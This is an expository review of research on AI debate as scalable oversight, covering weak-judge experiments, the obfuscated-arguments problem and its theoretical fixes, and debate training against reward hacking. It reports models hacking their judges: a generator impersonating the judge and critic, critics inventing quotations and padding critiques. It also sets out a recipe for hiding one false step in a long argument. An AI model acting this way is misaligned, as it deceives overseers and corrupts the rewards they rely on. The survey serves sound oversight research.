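*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) compared debate with open consultancy on tasks where the judge could see all the information. A model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended it. A critic, another copy of the same model, decided whether to agree, so neither copy had to defend an assigned position. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

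The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge handles right solutions and wrong ones. The strongest programming model solved about 74 per cent of its problems, so a judge who approved every solution would be 74 per cent accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 42 out of 100.

They also examined the judges' explanations to see how often a judge who reached the correct verdict had checked the solution for itself.

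| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy (%) | Judge checked, debate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88 | 91 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99 | 98 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67 | 53 |

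In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once the critic had spoken and tended to report the disagreement instead of investigating it. Because these two differences occurred together, the experiment cannot show which matters more, and five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The size of the gain also depended on the wording of the prompt. With a simpler prompt, the third pairing gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0.

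Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong solutions. The critic could give them something specific to test, such as an input that made a program fail. One critique was usually enough. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who saw the full debate in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. A second consultant used more computation but did not provide the same benefit on the programming problems.

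In those pairings, the judges scored within three points of the critics. With scores this close, it would be reasonable to skip the judge and use the critic's verdict if the critic were trustworthy, and these critics had no particular incentive to deceive anyone. But a critic that had learned to win by any means might object to every solution, and the judge's own checks would then be the only protection.

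### Letting the rivals change their minds

Debaters have to be persuasive, and a weak judge may mistake persuasiveness for correctness. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (July 2026), Jiang, Chen and colleagues had two models cooperate instead. The models look for the point that causes their disagreement, and either can adopt the other's answer.

The researchers chose 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. On average, weak judges were right:

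- 19.6 per cent of the time without help
- 49.2 per cent after a debate
- 57.0 per cent after reading two independent arguments
- 62.1 per cent after the models had tried to resolve their disagreement.

Debate's large gain over the unaided judge overstates its benefit, because picking one of the two models' answers at random would have been right 50 per cent of the time. The cooperative method has a similar problem, since always believing the better model in each pair would have scored 64.6 per cent.

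The judges contributed very little to the cooperative result. The two models eventually agreed in at least 96 per cent of cases, and the judge that the researchers examined nearly always accepted their shared answer. When both models settled on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap", the judge rarely corrected the error.

This explains why the method helped the weakest judges most. In an analysis of one pair of models, the method beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but lost by about three points with stronger ones. Judges learn something from the conflict if they can follow the argument; otherwise, they are better off letting the models settle it themselves. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honestly trying to find the answer. A model that wanted to hide a mistake could easily do so by persuading the other to agree.

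### People against model judges

The largest recent trial with people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026), had 507 participants in five experiments on ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about. Participants chose between two statements, saw arguments from Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. In the debates, two copies of the model each had three turns of up to 100 words. About half the participants in each experiment started with a false general belief about the subject.

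Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent in the main debate experiment but barely changed in the consultancy experiment, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

The sixteen-point gain after debate probably overstates the effect, because that group started below 50 per cent. If people with no idea of the answer simply guessed again, their score would tend to rise towards 50. Two other groups also read debates, before going on to discuss them. One improved from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent and the other from 50.5 to 54.3, though neither increase was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The average gain across the three groups was about ten points, which is probably a better estimate. A further group answered a different question on the same subject after the debate and scored 58.4 per cent, so people may have learned something about the subject as a whole.

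The failure of consultancy is consistent with *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), which found that when people were unsure of an answer, a single model could persuade them of a falsehood as easily as of the truth. People who were already confident in the truth, and so had less need of help, were harder to mislead.

Model judges did not benefit in the same way. The models in this table received no instructions about what to believe:

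| Judge | Accuracy before debate (%) | Accuracy after debate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Among the models, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Most of the models already knew the answers, so a debate could do more harm than good. Carro and colleagues also told models to hold false beliefs. In that condition, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent after a debate, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent. These results are hard to interpret because a model that keeps its false belief may be unconvinced or may just be following instructions.

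### Adding more judges

As with teachers, a group of judges should do better than one if they make different mistakes. Carro and colleagues combined their human participants' answers into group votes. The majority was right 62.5 per cent of the time after a debate, up from 43.1 per cent before it. Giving more weight to confident people raised the figure to 65.3 per cent. Talking the debate over in small groups didn't help, as participants were right 63.0 per cent of the time before the discussion and 62.2 per cent afterwards.

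When the judges were models, discussion sometimes made them less accurate. The researchers set up panels in which they told some judges to hold the true belief and others the false one. When all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, they tended to side with the majority. In panels of three, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8 per cent of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7 per cent of the time. Forcing the panel to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent.

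Seven-judge panels drawn from a pool of five different models improved from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent during discussion, while panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9 to 48.1. Different models probably share fewer mistakes, but the researchers also gave the judges in the mixed panels different personalities, so they could not tell which kind of variety had helped. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven made no reliable difference.

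### How wide a gap can debate cross?

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how success changes with the capability gap. They treated oversight as a contest between an overseer and a system trying to defeat it, and ranked models by their Elo ratings on a public website where people compare chatbots. A gap of 400 Elo points means people should prefer the stronger model's reply about ten times out of eleven.

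The researchers then calculated what would happen if a trusted model oversaw a slightly stronger one, which then oversaw a stronger one still, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the risk of failure builds up along the chain. With the best number of steps, they estimated these chances of success across a gap of 400 points:

| Contest | Chance that oversight succeeds (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Debate | 51.7 |
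| Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden traitor | 13.5 |
| Finding a back door planted in computer code | 10.0 |
| Stopping an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4 |

All four success rates fall further as the overseen system gets stronger. Debate did best by a wide margin, but it still failed almost half the time across this gap, so it is far from being a safeguard on its own. The figures also come from simplified games, and the debate result uses questions about common misconceptions, so they are more useful for comparing contests than for predicting real failures.

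In the debates, more capable models were better judges but hardly any better at winning as debaters. That would make it worthwhile to improve the judge, but on one of the other three question sets, more capable judges did little better. The debaters had also only been prompted to argue, so the results don't show how well a capable model could mislead a judge after training.

A single number for the gap also leaves out a lot. In Kenton and colleagues' results, debate seemed to need a judge weaker than the debaters but not too weak. The people in Carro and colleagues' trial presumably knew far less about the subjects than any of the larger model judges, yet they gained more. They may have been able to follow a short argument about the facts without knowing them beforehand. Elasky and colleagues offer a more practical test than overall ability, which is whether the critic is better than the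 judge at the particular task and whether the judge will check what the critic says.

### What changes with training

Supporters of debate can reply that most of these experiments do not test the main reason to use it. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train systems, and Kenton and colleagues note that, in theory, it gives accurate supervision only once the debaters have finished training on the judge's verdicts. In training, a system could choose its answer, and it would have a reason to tell the truth from the start if it expected an opponent to expose a false one. Most of the experiments cannot measure that effect because the researchers told one side to defend a false answer.

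This reply is right, but tests without training still matter, because training will reinforce the wrong behaviour if the judge often picks the wrong side. The tests show whether a judge's verdicts would at least initially push debaters in the right direction. The verdicts probably would when people judge debates about a text hidden from them, but when models judge with nothing hidden from them, it depends on the model and the task.

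The tests could also make debate look better than it is. Today's models may be unusually bad at defending a lie because developers have trained them to be honest, and training them to win debates could remove that weakness.

It is also unclear how well selecting persuasive arguments substitutes for training. Khan and colleagues found that selection made judges more accurate, but Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference when they picked the most persuasive of four arguments. Rebuttals changed almost no verdicts in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, but they might still matter in training if a critic whose objections will be rebutted learns to make ones that withstand rebuttal.

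## Can a dishonest system hide its error in a long argument?

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe debates about physics in which the honest side knew that the other side's conclusion was false but could not expose the mistake because it could not find it. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument is a long, plausible, false argument whose flaw nobody in the debate can locate.

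### How the physics debates got stuck

The debaters argued about physics problems involving icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The judges were recruited online and qualified only if they answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. They could follow an argument but probably could not solve the problems themselves.

The researchers kept finding ways for the dishonest side to win, and changed the rules to stop them:

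- Dishonest debaters dodged questions, so each side now had to list its claims, and the next round covered one disputed claim.
- They made ambiguous statements and chose a meaning later. The opponent could now question a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement. (With an AI debater, a saved copy would answer.)
- They steered the debate back to the same question again and again, so choosing the next topic now cost a small part of the debater's score.

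Obfuscated arguments were the problem the researchers could not fix. As far as they could tell, a debater could construct one for every physics question they had been studying. However, they didn't report how often such arguments won and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The experiments therefore show that the tactic exists, but not how well it works against a new opponent.

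### One flaw in a thousand steps

Suppose Alice defends a false answer with an argument of 1,000 steps. Every step is needed and exactly one is false. Checking a step closely would settle whether it is true, but there is only time to check one. Bob knows that Alice is wrong because he solved the problem in a different way, but he doesn't know which step is false, so he picks one to challenge at random. He has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false step, and Alice wins if he misses it.

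The judge learns almost nothing from finding that one step in a long argument is true. Consider a judge who initially thinks a 1,000-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one flaw. Checking one step at random and finding it true raises the probability that the argument is sound by about 0.025 percentage points. Checking 100 steps and finding them all true raises it from 50 to only 52.6 per cent.

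Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for such arguments in formal logic. Alice wants to defend a false statement, F. She picks another statement, A, that has an even chance of being true, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and the second counts as true because its condition isn't met. Exactly one claim is false either way, and Bob can't tell which without finding out whether A is true. Alice can split both claims again using new statements. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, and exactly one is false.

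Alice looks for a relevant claim that an honest debater might make. The claim should be one that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues for that claim and says it supports her answer. After enough rounds, she has either reached something true or collected several substantial falsehoods that the debate allows her to assume.

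### Why the judge can't just side with the doubter

One possible rule is that Bob wins if he is confident that the argument contains a flaw, even if he can't find it. But then a dishonest Bob could defeat any long true argument. Suppose all 1,000 of Alice's steps are true. Bob says that one of them must be wrong but he can't tell which, just as an honest Bob would say about a false argument. The judge checks a step and finds it true, but that would also happen 999 times out of 1,000 when one step is false. If the judge sides with Bob, long true arguments lose, but requiring him to point to the flaw lets long false arguments win almost every time.

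In a debate over whether the 617-digit number RSA-2048 is prime, each side can claim that the other's argument contains an error without saying where it is. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't find its factors, and there is no known fast way to find them. The honest debater presents the test and a proof that it works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of those claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which. The dishonest debater can likewise say that some step in the honest proof is wrong, without identifying it.

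Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, because the honest side could probably convince the judge that a mistake in a proof about a simple test would be easier to find than the factors of a huge number. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart because the honest ones were long too. Two of them had around 30 claims each, with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about a single claim to side with the honest debater. If 30 independent claims each have a 99 per cent chance of being true, there is only a 74 per cent chance that all of them are true.

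The judge also can't treat a contrived-looking argument as a sign of dishonesty. An expert may reach the right answer by intuition, then have to build a completely different argument for a judge who lacks that intuition.

### Decomposition without a liar

Iterated amplification can fail in the same way even if nobody is trying to deceive the overseer. Suppose the overseer wants to know whether RSA-2048 is prime, and asks the model whether there is a factor in each of 1,000 ranges that are equally likely to contain the smaller prime factor. The model doesn't know where that factor is, so its best guess for each range is "no". It is right 999 times out of 1,000, but the overseer combines the answers and wrongly concludes that the number is prime. The same model could have got the right answer by running a fast primality test.

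Barnes explained in a comment on the post that an obfuscated argument corresponds to a split of a question that includes subquestions the model can't answer. An overseer can't always tell such a split from a good one without expanding the whole tree of subquestions. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Irving said that any scalable oversight method could run into this problem if pushed far enough. That includes constitutional AI, in which a model judges outputs against written principles.

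Overseers can check some long arguments by sampling their steps. If a conclusion can be false only when at least 5 per cent of the steps are wrong, checking 50 random steps will catch an error at least 92 per cent of the time when the conclusion is false. Barnes and Christiano conclude that overseers can trust an argument if it is robust in this way, or short enough for the debaters to search completely. The theoretical replies rely on these two exceptions.

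### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), one debater writes out the whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. The other debater points to one step, and the judge checks it. An honest opponent can find a false step by checking them all, so a 1,000-step argument requires 1,000 checks from the opponent but still only one from the judge.

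Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the honest side in such a debate can always win in polynomial time, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. The original theorem assumed that the honest side had unlimited computing power too.

The theorem requires a complete argument short enough to write down. In the RSA example, Alice, the liar, loses because she can't meet this requirement. To show by trial division that the number has no factors, she would have to write out more than 10³⁰⁰ divisions, whereas the honest side can write out the fast test in a few thousand multiplications.

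The same assumption makes the method laborious for ordinary work. A system that wrote a large change to a program would have to document how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Recursive debate was attractive because the debaters would only have to expand the part they disagreed about. *How to Avoid Debate* drops the second debater and studies how a single system can prove its answer efficiently when some steps require human judgement.

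### Making the opponent give odds

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to keep most of the argument unwritten. Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, and Alice has to show that his odds are wrong:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes, and Alice earns more if Bob's estimate favours her answer.
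2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other. Together these imply a new probability for the original claim.
4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction Alice predicted, she wins points in proportion to the difference and Bob loses the same number. If it differs in the other direction, she loses points.
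5. Alice picks a subclaim and they repeat steps 2 to 4. At the end, human judgement settles a small claim directly.

The rewards get larger each round, so Bob can't profit from lying early and telling the truth at the end.

Suppose Alice splits her 1,000-step false argument into ten parts, splits each of those into ten, and then does so once more. Bob knows that one step is wrong but not where, so he gives each part a 90 per cent chance of being true after the first split, 99 per cent after the second and 99.9 per cent after the third. He also says that the ten original parts can't all be true, which is consistent with his view that Alice's conclusion is false.

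Alice now picks a single step and says that 99.9 per cent is too low. If the step is true, she gains 0.001 (before the reward is scaled for the round). If it is false, she loses 0.999. Her average gain is:

$$0.999 \times 0.001 - 0.001 \times 0.999 = 0$$

To do better, Alice would need information about the flaw's location that Bob's odds don't reflect. The proof rules this out by letting Bob consult Alice's own model as he works out his odds.

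The theorem shows that if Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim and has a sufficiently stable way to split the question, she can secure a positive average score against any Bob. If she is dishonest, there is a Bob with only somewhat more computing power who can keep her average score close to what she earns from her correct answers. The result for a dishonest Alice doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument leads to a true claim being rejected rather than a false one being accepted.

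### What the stability condition costs

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts lead to only small doubts about its conclusion. Suppose each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then changes with probability at most ρε, no matter how the changes in the answers are correlated.

For example, suppose 40 out of 60 studies find that a drug works. Overturning ten of those 40 would leave the studies evenly split, with no majority. If someone picked the ten at random, each positive study would have a one in four chance of being overturned. A doubt of one quarter about each positive study can therefore make the loss of the majority certain, so ρ is 4.

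An argument with ten parts that must all be true is much less stable. If exactly one part is false and it is equally likely to be any of them, each has a 10 per cent chance of being false, but the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 10. The honest physics arguments tended to be long chains of this kind. Prover-estimator debate can't efficiently distinguish such chains from obfuscated ones, so it rejects them unless the honest debater can find a more stable argument for the same answer.

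The proof's bound on Bob's work also grows fast. It contains a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per split. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. Each extra round also multiplies the bound by roughly ρ², because Alice's guaranteed reward for honesty shrinks and Bob's odds have to be more precise. Writing out the whole argument multiplies the work by $q$ each round, so by these bounds prover-estimator debate takes less work for very long arguments only if ρ² is smaller than $q$. With the drug example's ρ of 4, each split would need at least 17 subclaims, and $2^{3q}$ would be over two quadrillion. Trained models may need far less work than the worst-case proof allows, but the theorem doesn't yet show that the protocol is practical.

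An earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three of the current authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found the error and corrected the definition to use the probability of each subclaim taken separately.

The other major assumption is that Alice can correctly answer every subclaim in her honest argument. Irving explains in an online comment that the theorem would be suspect without it, because mathematicians can re-encode a problem so that a single fact affects many values, which would make almost any argument look stable. But Alice could not know all those values.

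### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) is about the judge's effort rather than the debaters'. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. The paper showed that a judge could settle a million-step calculation by reading 23 bits.

Of the 23 bits the judge reads for the million-step calculation, 20 identify the step that Bob disputes, and the other three are Alice's result for that step and its two inputs. A trillion-step calculation would need only 43 bits, because doubling the length adds just one. For any problem that debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits needs to grow only with the logarithm of the question's length. It usually can't grow more slowly, because when the answer depends on every part of the question, the judge's reading has to grow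 at least logarithmically, even if the judge picks what to read at random.

The result assumes that both debaters are all-powerful, so it doesn't solve the obfuscated arguments problem. If Bob could name the flawed step in Alice's 1,000-step argument, a judge would need to read only 13 bits to catch the flaw, but Bob can't identify the step. Those bits can also take a long time to assess if one of them answers a question such as whether a witness is credible.

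### Do the theorems apply to informal questions?

In formal problems, the debaters know what counts as a step. Barnes and Christiano doubt that much expert knowledge can be broken into such steps. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may correctly sense that one approach will get messy, but have no argument for it that a layperson could check. Experts can justifiably be 90 per cent confident in many more answers than they could explain step by step. Barnes and Christiano think many important decisions depend on this kind of judgement, and that overseers would have to trust what a model has learned from data rather than verify it through debate.

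The theorems also assume that human judgement gives a definite answer to each small question. A commenter on the post objected that most bad arguments do not work like flawed proofs. People on opposite sides of a religious or political dispute hold nearly consistent worldviews, and each side's assumptions justify rejecting the other's steps, so there may be no flawed step that both would recognise. This is a good reason not to expect debate to settle such disputes, but it is a weaker objection to using debate for questions like whether a program contains a back door.

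"We don't have a good solution to this problem," Irving told 80,000 Hours. He argues for theoretical work because AI companies' evidence comes from models that people can still largely supervise, and it may not carry over to superintelligent ones. A mathematical model is one way to study superintelligent systems before anyone builds them. Even in a simplified setting, a proof that one protocol fails where another works could help companies choose which to try. He also expects AI to speed up this research, because computers can check proofs.

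*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025), which Irving wrote with colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, also treats the problem as open. It lists a solution to obfuscated arguments as a requirement, along with good human input and a guarantee that training explores enough possible behaviours.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, is much more pessimistic. He debated Irving at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), they began by stating beliefs that the other might reject. Yudkowsky said he expected superalignment, the alignment of superhuman systems, to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving strongly disagreed.

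Yudkowsky's claim is about institutions, so a theorem about debate could not refute it on its own. Even if prover-estimator debate worked as intended, a company would have to train its systems long enough, notice if honest arguments were losing and accept the extra cost. Irving shares part of this worry. He told 80,000 Hours that the methods that work may be slower and more expensive than those that don't, which would make them hard to choose for companies racing each other. He thinks even a little government coordination could be enough to change that.

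### Why later experiments may have missed it

Irving says that experiments since 2020 have been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. In the trial by Carro and colleagues, for example, each debater had at most 300 words, which is hardly enough for an argument with hundreds of dependent steps. Irving also told 80,000 Hours that models lose accuracy after a few rounds of adversarial argument, whereas people can debate for hours.

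The number of debates matters as well as their length. If the tactic succeeded in 2 per cent of debates, a set of 100 would have a 13 per cent chance of including no successful cases. Training could still make the tactic common because it rewards whatever wins.

A direct test would vary the length of the argument. One expert would use Barnes and Christiano's method to defend a false answer in 10, 100 or 1,000 steps, and an equally skilled opponent who knew the right answer would have a fixed time to name the false step. If opponents were only guessing, their success rate would fall about tenfold each time the argument became ten times longer. If the rate hardly fell, opponents would be using their knowledge of the subject to find the flaw, and obfuscation would be a much smaller threat. The judges would also need to see true arguments of the same lengths, with an opponent rewarded for casting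 doubt, because a judge who distrusts every long argument would score well if tested only on false ones.

Teaching debaters to obfuscate would show whether the tactic works, but not whether AI systems would discover it themselves. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think AI systems are likely to discover it in some settings, because it emerged naturally in the 2020 experiments. But some of the debaters in those experiments were also helping the researchers think through problems with the rules. Irving hopes to see more trials with people and more datasets designed to probe for obfuscated arguments. Researchers could also train debaters on questions with known answers, without teaching them to obfuscate, and examine the debates that the honest side loses. If a growing share of those losses came from long arguments that the honest debater knew were false but could not find the flaw in, the systems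 would be learning to obfuscate. If honest debaters usually lost because they had not noticed anything wrong, better debaters might be enough.

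## What happens when systems are trained to win the judge's approval?

A judge can be right most of the time and still be a bad source of reward. Suppose a judge accepts only 2 per cent of wrong solutions, and a system that can't solve a problem writes 100 different wrong solutions. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87 per cent. Training then makes solutions like the accepted one more likely. If whatever fooled the judge also works on other problems, the system will learn to use it there too, and the judge will soon accept far more than 2 per cent of the system's wrong solutions.

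Researchers call it judge hacking when a system wins the judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by being right. Behaviour cloning avoids this problem because it doesn't reward persuasion. Debate does reward persuasion, and relies on the opponent to expose attempts to exploit the judge.

### From winning debates to giving better answers

An early success came on questions about short stories that the judge could not read. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a model debated copies of itself and was then trained to favour the speeches that did better with the judge. This made the judge about 4 percentage points more accurate, a gain too consistent to be chance. Training a consultant to persuade the judge without an opponent brought no such improvement. Anthropic had trained debaters in 2023 but found no significant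 gain. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a co-author of the 2024 paper explained that an earlier judge had been too easy to exploit, so the team trained one whose confidence was closer to its accuracy.

The debaters in that experiment had to defend an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. The result therefore shows that training can help a judge pick the right side, but not whether training by debate makes a system give better answers, which is what an overseer wants.

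Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested that directly in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model supplies the reward. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. The judge could solve 66.7 per cent of the test problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

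Each debate had a generator, Alice, and a critic, Bob:

1. Alice reasons in private, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob, who is the same model with a different prompt, reads the solution and writes a critique.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is right. It does this eight times.
4. Alice's reward, r, is the share of the votes she wins, and Bob's is 1 − r. If six votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.
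5. Training updates the model in both roles.

For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained the same model with no critic, so that the judge saw only Alice's solution. They also trained it with rewards based on the correct answers, as an approximate upper bound. In the other runs, they used the correct answers only to score the results.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems (%) |
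| --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 72.6 |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7 |
| Correct answers | 77.3 |

Debate gained 2.1 points out of a possible 4.7:

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 0.45$$

The baseline for this 45 per cent is the best score the strong model reached when the judge worked without a critic. In weak-to-strong training, the baseline is the weak teacher's own score, so the figures aren't quite comparable.

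The table pools three runs without a critic and four with a critic, and the ceiling comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87 per cent probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

### Why a stable judge matters more than two points

When the judge worked alone, Alice's accuracy rose, peaked and then fell, while her reward kept rising. Nobody can find that peak without knowing the correct answers, so an overseer who could see only the reward would have kept training and ended up with a worse model. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for the rest of the run, so an overseer could stop at almost any late point and get a model about as good as the best one.

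Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. It is 1 if the judge is always right and about 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here the judge accepts $a$ right solutions and $b$ wrong ones, and rejects $c$ right solutions and $d$ wrong ones.

Suppose Alice gets 70 out of 100 problems right, and the judge accepts 63 of her right solutions and 6 of her wrong ones. The MCC is 0.69. Alice then learns to sound more authoritative without getting better at mathematics, and the judge accepts 69 right solutions and 27 wrong ones. Her average reward rises from 0.69 to 0.96, but the MCC falls to 0.20. In the real runs, the MCC fell steadily when the judge worked alone and held up much longer with a critic.

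Without a critic, Alice learned crude tricks. She added comments to her solutions pretending to be the judge or Bob, and sometimes she declared the problem flawed. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of her solutions contained this impersonation, and by 60 per cent nearly all of them did. Meanwhile, the judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but she didn't learn to impersonate the judge or Bob.

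Hacking also seems to carry over to new problems more easily than skill does. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the problems, the models overfitted, but this harmed the model rewarded for correct answers much more than the one rewarded by the judge. They suggest that a trick that fools the judge on one problem works on most others, whereas a mathematical technique helps only with certain problems. If so, training on a few hackable problems could lead a model to fool the judge on many others.

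Besides adding a critic, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable with two players, and only half of each batch went to improving Alice's solutions. Slower learning alone could delay hacking, though it is less likely to explain the higher peak. A run without a critic at the same slow rate would help separate the critic's effect from that of slower learning.

Two other ideas for protecting the judge failed. Showing it a pair of solutions and asking which was better led to faster hacking. Asking Alice to write short numbered steps, which should have made her work easier to check, lowered her peak accuracy and eventually made the hacking worse. The second result is discouraging for the simplest form of task decomposition, in which the system divides up its own answer and nobody has a reason to look for the flawed step.

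### The critic can hack the judge too

In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer until he won almost every debate. The judge favoured long critiques whether or not they were right. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to hacking the judge unless researchers restrict the players. They solved the problem by penalising Bob for exceeding a word limit, and limits of 50, 100 and 150 words gave similar results. At 150 words, Bob used more bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, but Alice's accuracy remained stable.

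The limit can hinder an honest critic, who may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake to a weaker judge. Researchers also had to notice what Bob was doing before they could set the limit. Length is easy to notice and cap, but an overseer may not recognise the next trick, or may have no simple way to ban it.

Bob's instructions made little difference. One prompt called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions, which he did often early in training but rarely by the end. Another prompt, which asked for the strongest case against Alice, produced the same behaviour. He sometimes pointed out steps Alice had skipped and sometimes quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real.

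Alice's opponent behaved worse when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to under 50 words. He invented quotations and falsely said that Alice had misread the question, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable and raised her accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge. But she won partly by using capital letters and making accusations of her own, so the arguments improved less than the answers did.

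### Similar experiments, different results

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, trained a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on the harder questions from MATH, a standard set of competition problems, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. Accuracy rose throughout training. With this judge, the debate runs finished with accuracy between that of runs trained on the judge's verdicts alone and that of runs trained on the correct answers. The results come from a single random seed.

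But the judge got much worse. After about 50 steps of training in the longer version of the debate, it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn solutions in strong language regardless of their quality. It sometimes agreed with the solution in its first speech and then attacked it in its last, when the other side could no longer answer.

The solutions kept improving under a judge that rejected most of them, probably because this kind of training compares solutions to the same problem with one another. Suppose the judge accepts right solutions 10 per cent of the time and wrong ones 2 per cent of the time. If half the attempts are right, the average reward is 0.06, so right solutions score on average 0.04 above it and wrong ones 0.04 below. Acceptance rates of 90 and 82 per cent would give the same differences. The training signal disappears only when the judge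 accepts right and wrong solutions at the same rate, as it would if the critic won every time.

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) tests a substitute for training that takes fewer resources. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which came to over 50,000 texts per question. A weaker model judged them. The researchers could calculate what would happen if each side picked the best of several attempts, and vary the selection pressure on each side separately. When solutions to programming problems were selected only for the judge's approval, they won more often but were right less often. Adding a critic reversed this. Having the critic pick the best of ten critiques made almost no further difference.

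| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Method | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Picking the best of several attempts |
| Tasks | Hard competition mathematics | Easier competition mathematics | Programming, formal proofs, visual puzzles |
| Main judge | Reasons at length | Small and easily swayed | Gives a one-word verdict |
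| Last speaker | Critic, or Alice if she rebuts | Critic | Critic, or solver if it rebuts |
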